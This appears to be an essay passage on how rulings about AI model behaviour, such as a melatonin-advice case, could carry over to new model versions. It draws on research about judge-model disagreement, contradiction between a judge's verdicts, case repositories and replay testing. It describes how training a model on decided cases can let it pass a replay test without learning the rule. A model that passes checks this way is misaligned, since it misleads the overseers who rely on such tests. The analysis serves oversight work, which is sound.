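Developers replace AI models even faster than the US Department of Commerce replaced its dumping margins. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later. If Anthropic kept up this pace and a review body took two years to rule on a complaint about Fable 5, four newer versions would be out by the time of the ruling. Strasbourg's incremental approach would be far too slow, since the sixteen years from *Rees* to *Goodwin* would span 38 versions at that pace.

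Suppose a parent asks a model whether a ten-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep. The model replies that melatonin is generally considered safe at that age and suggests trying it for a few weeks. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) used this exchange as a test case; what follows is invented. The developer's model specification, a written statement of how its models should behave, forbids regulated advice, including medical advice. An independent body rules that the answer violated the specification. A month later the developer releases a new version, which might give the same answer, give a more careful one, or vary between the two.

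### The model, the specification and the interpreter

In its ruling, the body found that a particular model gave the answer, and it interpreted the rule as forbidding answers of that kind. A new model affects only the factual finding. If the new version tells the parent to ask a pediatrician, the developer has complied, and the body can still apply its interpretation to the next complaint.

A change in the specification can make a ruling's interpretation outdated. For example, the developer might add that its models may give general information about products sold without a prescription. Even if the model behaved exactly as before, the ruling would then interpret a rule that no longer exists in that form, like the honey ruling after the dozen countries rewrote their treaty.

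The interpreter of a rule can also change. People cannot read every answer, so developers often use another AI model, known as a judge model, to decide whether an answer follows a rule. If the developer replaces the judge model, the same answer may get a different verdict under the same rule, much as CMS and LG&E got different rulings from different arbitrators. The tests for carrying over a trade ruling compare measures or treaties, and none accounts for a change of judge.

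A release can change the model, the judge and the specification at once, but a review body that has kept the old model's answers can separate the effects. It would first have the new judge review those answers under the old specification, and any clear change in the verdicts would come from the judge. It would then have the old judge review the new model's answers, also under the old specification, to see how far the model had changed. This works only if the old judge is still available. A developer can withdraw a judge that runs on its own servers, so a body that wants its rulings to last would do better to use a judge model it can download and keep.

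### How often interpreters disagree

AI models used as judges often disagree about whether a response follows a short rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. Five downloadable models judged whether answers from real ChatGPT conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 percent of them. The five models included two generations each of Qwen and Gemma, so some of the disagreement may have been between versions of the same model.

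He and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly the judges split but not which side is right. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of judges who gave each verdict. With base-2 logarithms and two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when one dissents, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

Such disagreement can also change how models behave. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle, and the developer uses those verdicts in training. A judge that applies a broad definition of "harm" would tend to produce a more cautious model than one that applies a narrow definition. Replacing only the judge may therefore change how the trained model behaves.

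Lawyers try to limit disagreement by agreeing on a method of interpretation, and He and colleagues tried the same with models acting as judges. They wrote twelve sets of instructions based on American doctrines for reading statutes. One told the judge to keep narrowly to the words, another to read them broadly in light of their purpose, and the other ten drew on more specific doctrines. They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the judges most. On all five, the judges disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no instructions about method.

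No method worked for everything. Many of the twelve methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The gains might also be smaller for clearer rules, since the experiment used the least clear ones. Similarly, the tribunals in the Argentine cases all had the same customary rules of treaty interpretation but still read Article XI differently.

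Without instructions, all five models leaned toward broad readings, some much more than others, though for a few rules most gave narrow readings. A developer that replaces its judge without specifying a method may therefore unintentionally make a rule stricter or looser. Including the method in each ruling would let a later judge at least try to use the same one.

The developer could instead rewrite the rule. He et al. had a model revise five ambiguous rules, then had a single judge apply the old and new wording using all twelve methods. For a rule about minimizing "long-term risks for humanity", average entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016. But a revision can produce agreement by requiring less. The original rule on torture required a response to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A pasta recipe plainly satisfies the new rule, but a strict reader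 could say it breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, a ruling against an answer that stayed neutral about torture would no longer hold under the revised rule.

### One rule among many

A judge may also apply a rule differently depending on which other rules it is given. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation in the melatonin exchange when Liao and colleagues gave it only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when they gave it the whole set of rules.

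One study tested whether AI models judge a scenario differently when they see one rule alone or the full set of rules. It used 500 scenarios and a simplified version of OpenAI's specification containing 57 rules. Six judge models decided whether each scenario broke each rule under both conditions, and every judgment was repeated five times because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Depending on the judge, between 65 and 79 percent of the rules showed a statistically significant difference, and the judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the full set.

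Some of this leniency may be correct. Lawyers also read a provision in light of the provisions around it, and an answer that seems too long under a rule about brevity may be fine once the judge sees a rule about thoroughness. This justification is less convincing for rules that should have no exceptions. One such rule forbids the model from pursuing goals other than those it was given, and all six judges were less likely to find a violation of it when they saw it alongside the other rules.

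Liao and colleagues also counted how often a judge's verdict on the whole set of rules contradicted its separate verdicts on each rule. The two should match, because an answer that breaks any rule also breaks the set. They conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Random error could explain part of that increase. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 1 percent of its separate verdicts, it has about a 44 percent chance of doing so at least once in 57 verdicts, and one such mistake is enough to contradict a verdict that the answer complies with the whole set. But random error would not make judges repeatedly lenient on the same rules.

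These results suggest that a ruling may not stand even when its rule stays the same. If the body judged the melatonin answer against the rule on regulated advice alone, and the developer checks its next model version against the whole specification, the developer might report that the problem has gone even if the model gives the same answer. Adding an unrelated rule could have a similar effect. A ruling should therefore record which rules the judge saw, and the developer should recheck old cases whenever it changes any part of the specification.

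The remedies Liao and colleagues tried had mixed results. Requiring judges to go through the rules one by one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training the judge Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its rate of contradiction from 71 to 38 percent. The researchers also used a program to revise the rules. The two best revisions stated which rules took priority, and they resolved the contradiction in 18 and 21 percent of scenarios and created a new one in 4 percent.

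### Writing rulings into the rule

Another way to preserve a ruling is to add it to the text that every later judge will read. Berlin and Swanda tried this at the technology company Cisco for categories of harmful content such as harassment (*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, 2026). They had models from different companies classify the same conversations. When the models disagreed, an AI system traced the disagreement to a gap in the definition and drafted a ruling to fill it. A person could then accept, change or reject the draft. The definition of harassment grew to more than 300 lines.

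In a test on ChatGPT conversations that were not used to develop the definitions, the detailed definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions. Three leading models reading the detailed definitions also agreed with each other more often than three people reading them did. For nonviolent crime, the people failed to agree unanimously on about 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and the models on 84.

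This is the best evidence so far that rulings can carry over to a new interpreter. WTO members could have done something similar by adopting official interpretations, but never did. The new interpreter must be capable enough to use the text. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models in the test, still disagreed with the leading models about ten times as often as those models disagreed with each other. The experiment is also better evidence about judges than about the models they judge. A chatbot's developer could adopt a 300-line definition of medical advice and still release a version that recommends melatonin.

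### Deciding by past cases

Some researchers want to use past cases directly instead of turning them into rules. Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this in *Case Law Grounding* on decisions that depend on a community's standards. The tasks were to decide whether moderators should remove a comment in three Reddit communities, and to rate how toxic a post was by the standards of two groups of survey participants.

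One system finds the 15 past cases whose wording is most similar to the new one. A person or a model then marks each case as either a precedent or not applicable (the equivalent of distinguishing it), and the system bases its decision on the precedents. In four of the five groups tested, this method matched the group's own decisions more often than applying written guidelines did. The gain was 16 to 23 percentage points when people chose the precedents and 21 to 33 points when a model did.

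The human participants in Chen and Zhang's study also gave their own decisions after they had reviewed the past cases. In the four groups where the system had beaten the guidelines, these decisions were no more accurate than those made under the guidelines. This comes close to Ten Cate's strict test of precedent, because the system sometimes overrode what the participant thought was right. When it did, the participant had usually misjudged the community. In the remaining group, a Reddit community that judges whether people behaved badly, only the participants' own decisions clearly beat the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community may have differed because it tolerates doubtful posts.

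The experiment favors precedent in one respect. A decision counts as accurate if it matches the decision of the community that supplied the precedents. Ten Cate objected that judges repeat mistakes, but if moderators had consistently removed harmless comments, a system that repeated this mistake would have scored well. The experiment also compared ways of deciding rather than successive versions of a model.

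Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a collection of cases that could outlast any particular model. They began with 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. In workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of response would be appropriate and which facts mattered, such as whether children played the game. GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one of those facts at a time, and the researchers planned to have members of the public judge possible responses to each.

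The collection is separate from the model, so a developer could give it to each new version without starting again. The workshops and the variations show that people can build such a collection, but Feng and colleagues left it to later work to test whether different models would apply the cases consistently.

The approach also inherits an old problem with precedent. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. A collection of cases does not show which similarities should count, beyond the ones the experts happened to choose. The melatonin ruling might cover any advice about children, any advice about medicines, or only advice to start taking something. Caputo proposes that the public help decide which similarities matter. He also notes that nobody had yet used case-based reasoning to train a language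 model or align it with human values.

In a footnote, Caputo suggests that jurisprudence constante might be worth exploring for AI. He does not develop the idea, but it seems well suited to models that change every few months. A single ruling on Fable 5 would carry little weight in a review of Fable 5.2. But if reviewers had read the rule the same way for four successive versions, the next reviewer would need to give a good reason for reading it differently. At five months per version, such a line of rulings could form in little more than a year, whereas the Strasbourg court took decades.

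The line of rulings would mean much less if the same judge model, or its close relatives, had produced them all. Ten Cate's point about counting votes applies here. Berlin and Swanda used models from different companies because models from one family tend to share biases. If developers trained a new judge on earlier rulings, its agreement with those rulings would be no evidence that they were right.

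### Rules already in force

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about which posts to allow, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), earlier decisions have "precedential value", and the Board should treat them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. The charter is still the Board's primary governing document under the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025).

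This gives earlier decisions more weight than the International Law Commission's "may be followed", but does not require cogent reasons for departing from them. The charter also has a safeguard like the Appellate Body's exchange of views. The whole Board reviews a panel's decision before it becomes final, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.

The charter is less helpful on what else a ruling covers. If Meta finds identical content in a parallel context, it must consider whether it can feasibly apply the decision there too. That rule works for a photograph that many people have posted, but a model may word its answer about melatonin differently every time. A body that reviewed AI models would therefore have to define the kind of answer its ruling covered.

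The European Union has guidance on when a changed model counts as a new one, although it is meant to determine who has duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run", when a developer first trains the model on a huge body of data (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the same developer does to the model afterward, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, leaves it the same model.

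A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission treats a modification of that size as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For the most powerful models, that threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

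The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

The Commission's test is the wrong one for deciding whether a ruling carries over to a new version, because it does not depend on how the model behaves. A little fine-tuning could remove the melatonin answer or make it much more common, and the Commission would still regard the model as the same. A new pre-training run would create a new model even if the answer stayed the same. The test does stop a developer from escaping its duties by fine-tuning a model and renaming it, but a review body would still have to check whether the new version showed the behaviour it had ruled against.

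### Replaying decided cases

The body could test the new model on its decided cases. Suppose it has ruled on 200 exchanges and kept the prompts. It runs each prompt five times on both the old and new versions, and the same judge reviews all the answers. The old version breaks the rules in 10 of its 1,000 runs and the new version in 30.

Breaches have risen from 1 percent to 3 percent. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.0062. The 0.02 difference is then about 3.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

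But runs of the same prompt may not be independent. At the extreme, each version either always breaks the rules on a given prompt or never does, so the last four runs add no information to the first. The old version then fails on 2 of 200 prompts and the new one on 6. The standard error rises to about 0.014, and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. If r is the correlation between runs of the same case, the variance is 1 + 4r times what it would be for independent runs:

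| Correlation between runs of a case | Number of independent runs that 1,000 runs are worth | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.4 |

The difference falls below two standard errors, a common threshold, once the correlation passes about 0.4. Liao and colleagues handled the same problem by calculating their margins of error from whole scenarios instead of individual runs. A review body can usually get a firmer answer by adding cases rather than repeating the ones it has. If runs of a case always agreed, the body would need about 390 cases to detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent at two standard errors.

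It could also compare the versions case by case, since both faced the same prompts. Suppose each version gets the same result every time it runs a given prompt, and the new version fails the two cases the old one failed, plus four more. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight, so this is still weak evidence that the new version is worse overall.

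The total matters less if the body wants to know whether the developer has complied with one particular ruling. If the new version recommends melatonin in all five runs, the developer has clearly not complied, whatever happened in the other 199 cases. Five good answers are much less conclusive, because a model that breaks the rule one time in five will still pass all five runs about a third of the time.

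### How far the comparison with courts holds

A review body can put the melatonin question to a new model on the day of its release, whereas nobody can rerun *Rees* to see how the British government would have reacted if it had lost in 1986. This avoids one of the main difficulties in the zeroing dispute, where the European Communities had to prove from incomplete records that Commerce was still using the method. A body with access to the model could test whether the old behavior had continued instead of presuming that it had.

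The body would still need precedent for how to read the rule. A replay can show that the new version recommends melatonin in three runs out of five, but not whether the rule forbids it. The body could presume that its earlier reading stands unless the developer gives cogent reasons to change it, such as a new rule in the specification or a fact the body had overlooked. It would then retest the model at every release but reopen the interpretation only occasionally. Researchers have tried parts of this arrangement separately, but the combination is only a proposal.

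Courts are also used to deciding whether a government broke a rule, but a model may break a rule only some of the time. The body would therefore have to set a limit on the breach rate. It could not demand that a model never give a certain answer, because no number of tests could prove that it never would. Even 1,000 independent runs without a breach are compatible with a true breach rate of about 0.3 percent. Each ruling would need its own limit, since a higher rate might be acceptable for a rule about brevity than for one about medical advice.

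The biggest difference is what happens after a ruling. When a customs ministry complies with the honey ruling by removing the laboratory's share from its fee, it achieves what the ruling was meant to achieve. A developer could comply in a similar way by training its next model on the 200 decided cases. But the model might learn the right answers to those prompts without learning the rule behind them. It would then pass the replay and still tell another parent to try some other sleep aid for a few weeks. Training on the cases would have made them useless as a test, even though the developer could claim full compliance.

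Researchers usually avoid this by keeping some cases out of training. He and colleagues, for example, tested their rewritten rules on conversations they had not used in the rewriting. A review body could do the same by preparing several versions of each decided case, perhaps with the method Feng and colleagues used to vary one fact at a time. It might change the child's age or replace melatonin with another product, then release some versions for training and keep the rest secret.

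Keeping test cases secret makes it harder for a body to get developers to accept its rulings. The Oversight Board publishes its decisions with reasons, so anyone can check whether it treats like cases alike. A developer that failed on hidden cases could not check whether they resembled the published ones, or argue that they differed in a relevant way. The body could reveal the hidden cases after each test and write new ones for the next version, but at the current pace of model releases it would have to do so every few months.
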